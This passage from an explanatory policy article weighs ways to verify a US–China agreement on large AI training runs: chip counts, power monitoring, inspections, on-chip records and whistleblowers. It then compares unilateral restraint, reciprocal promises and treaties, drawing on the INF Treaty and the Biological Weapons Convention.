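Chips remain the main point of dispute. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Fudan University calls chips the most readily verifiable test of each side's sincerity. Amodei's wish to negotiate while keeping the controls makes sense if the aim is to protect the American lead. But it gives China less reason to join, since easing the controls is the obvious thing to offer in return.

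### How could anyone check?

Suppose the two countries agreed to notify each other before starting any training run of more than 10^26 operations, the size above which California's SB 53 applies. An H100 chip does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a run of this size would take about 32,000 chips 90 days. The chips, their servers and cooling would draw around 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes.

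| Method | What it can detect | What a cheat can hide | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much compute a country or company could use | Smuggled or undeclared chips, and what any chip is doing | Partly, through sales records and export licences |
| Power use | Large data centres, from satellite images and electricity records | The purpose of the computing, or a run spread over many sites | Yes, as intelligence and outside research |
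| Inspections | Training records, code and safety practices at declared sites | Secret sites, and records that staff remove beforehand | At a few companies by invitation, but not between the two states |
| On-chip records | Whether a chip took part in an undeclared run | Work on older chips, or on chips with altered software | As research proposals |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and orders to deceive inspectors | Projects with few staff, or staff too frightened to speak | Legal protection in some places, including California |

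New chips would be much easier to count than chips already in use. Very few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each one as it left the factory. Estimates of the chips already in use are less certain. The gap between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips alone is enough for about 40 simultaneous training runs of 32,000 chips each.

Power monitoring would detect a new 45-megawatt site, but a developer could divide the work among ten ordinary-looking data centres. This would slow training, because the sites have to keep exchanging results. An operator could also switch a site that already serves millions of customers to training at night, with little change in its electricity use.

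On-chip records could fill this gap. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they are working on. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to check that the snapshots matched those records. If 1% of a country's chips had taken part in a secret run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). The sample has to cover undeclared chips too, so inspectors would need a good count of all the country's chips. Both countries would also have to trust hardware that one of them designed, and China already worries that American chips could contain hidden controls.

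Inspectors and whistleblowers can find out things that machines cannot record, such as why a company ran an experiment. But inspectors could steal secrets, so each government would want to choose what they see. Whistleblowers run far greater risks in a country where the government treats disclosure as treason. A check that relied mainly on whistleblowers would therefore expose American breaches more readily than Chinese ones.

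No single method has to be very reliable. If three independent methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a breach, together they would expose it 66% of the time, just above the 62% that deters cheating in the game. In practice the methods aren't fully independent, since a training run hidden at a secret site would escape both the inspectors and the sample of chips. All of them would also miss progress that doesn't need a large run, such as a better training method that a small team tests on a few hundred chips.

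### Going first, going together or signing a treaty

A state or company can restrain itself at once without anyone's permission, but doing so gives a rival that gains by going fast no new reason to slow down. In Gan's model, restraint by one laboratory produced about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. Acting alone makes most sense for precautions that slow development only slightly, such as protecting model weights.

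A conditional promise gives the rival a reason to respond. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from its own territory. The treaty left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections.

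One government might promise to delay training runs above the agreed size for six months at a time, and to renew the promise only if the other did the same. The government that went first would risk at most six months of unmatched delay. The promise needs a precise condition, because "we will slow down if China does" lets each side claim that the other has not slowed enough. Companies making similar promises would also face legal risk, because American regulators have treated a public invitation to collude as illegal even when no agreement follows.

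A treaty can set up inspections and penalties that a promise lacks, and it is harder for the next government to drop. It is also slow to make. The US Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and a president who opposes global AI rules is unlikely to seek that approval. Reciprocal promises are a more realistic start, provided they cover something both sides can already observe.

### Two arms-control treaties

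The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 worked for many years. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Because the treaty banned a whole class of land-based missiles, a single one proved a breach. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories to check departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. The inspectors had no right to roam the factory and learn its other secrets. These inspections ended in 2001 as planned. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

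The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed to stop the largest programme it was meant to prohibit. The United States had renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspections, and complaints went to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Defectors later revealed the scale of the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

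Chip factories resemble the missile factories because there are few of them and inspectors can count what they make. Posting inspectors at factory gates is also a useful model for checking AI sites without exposing all their secrets. The missile treaty's complete ban wouldn't suit chips, since hospitals and banks use the same ones as a forbidden training run. This makes AI more like biology, where a laboratory can switch quickly from making vaccines to making weapons. An agreement on AI would therefore need to check how people use permitted equipment, which the missile treaty mostly avoided and the biological convention never attempted.
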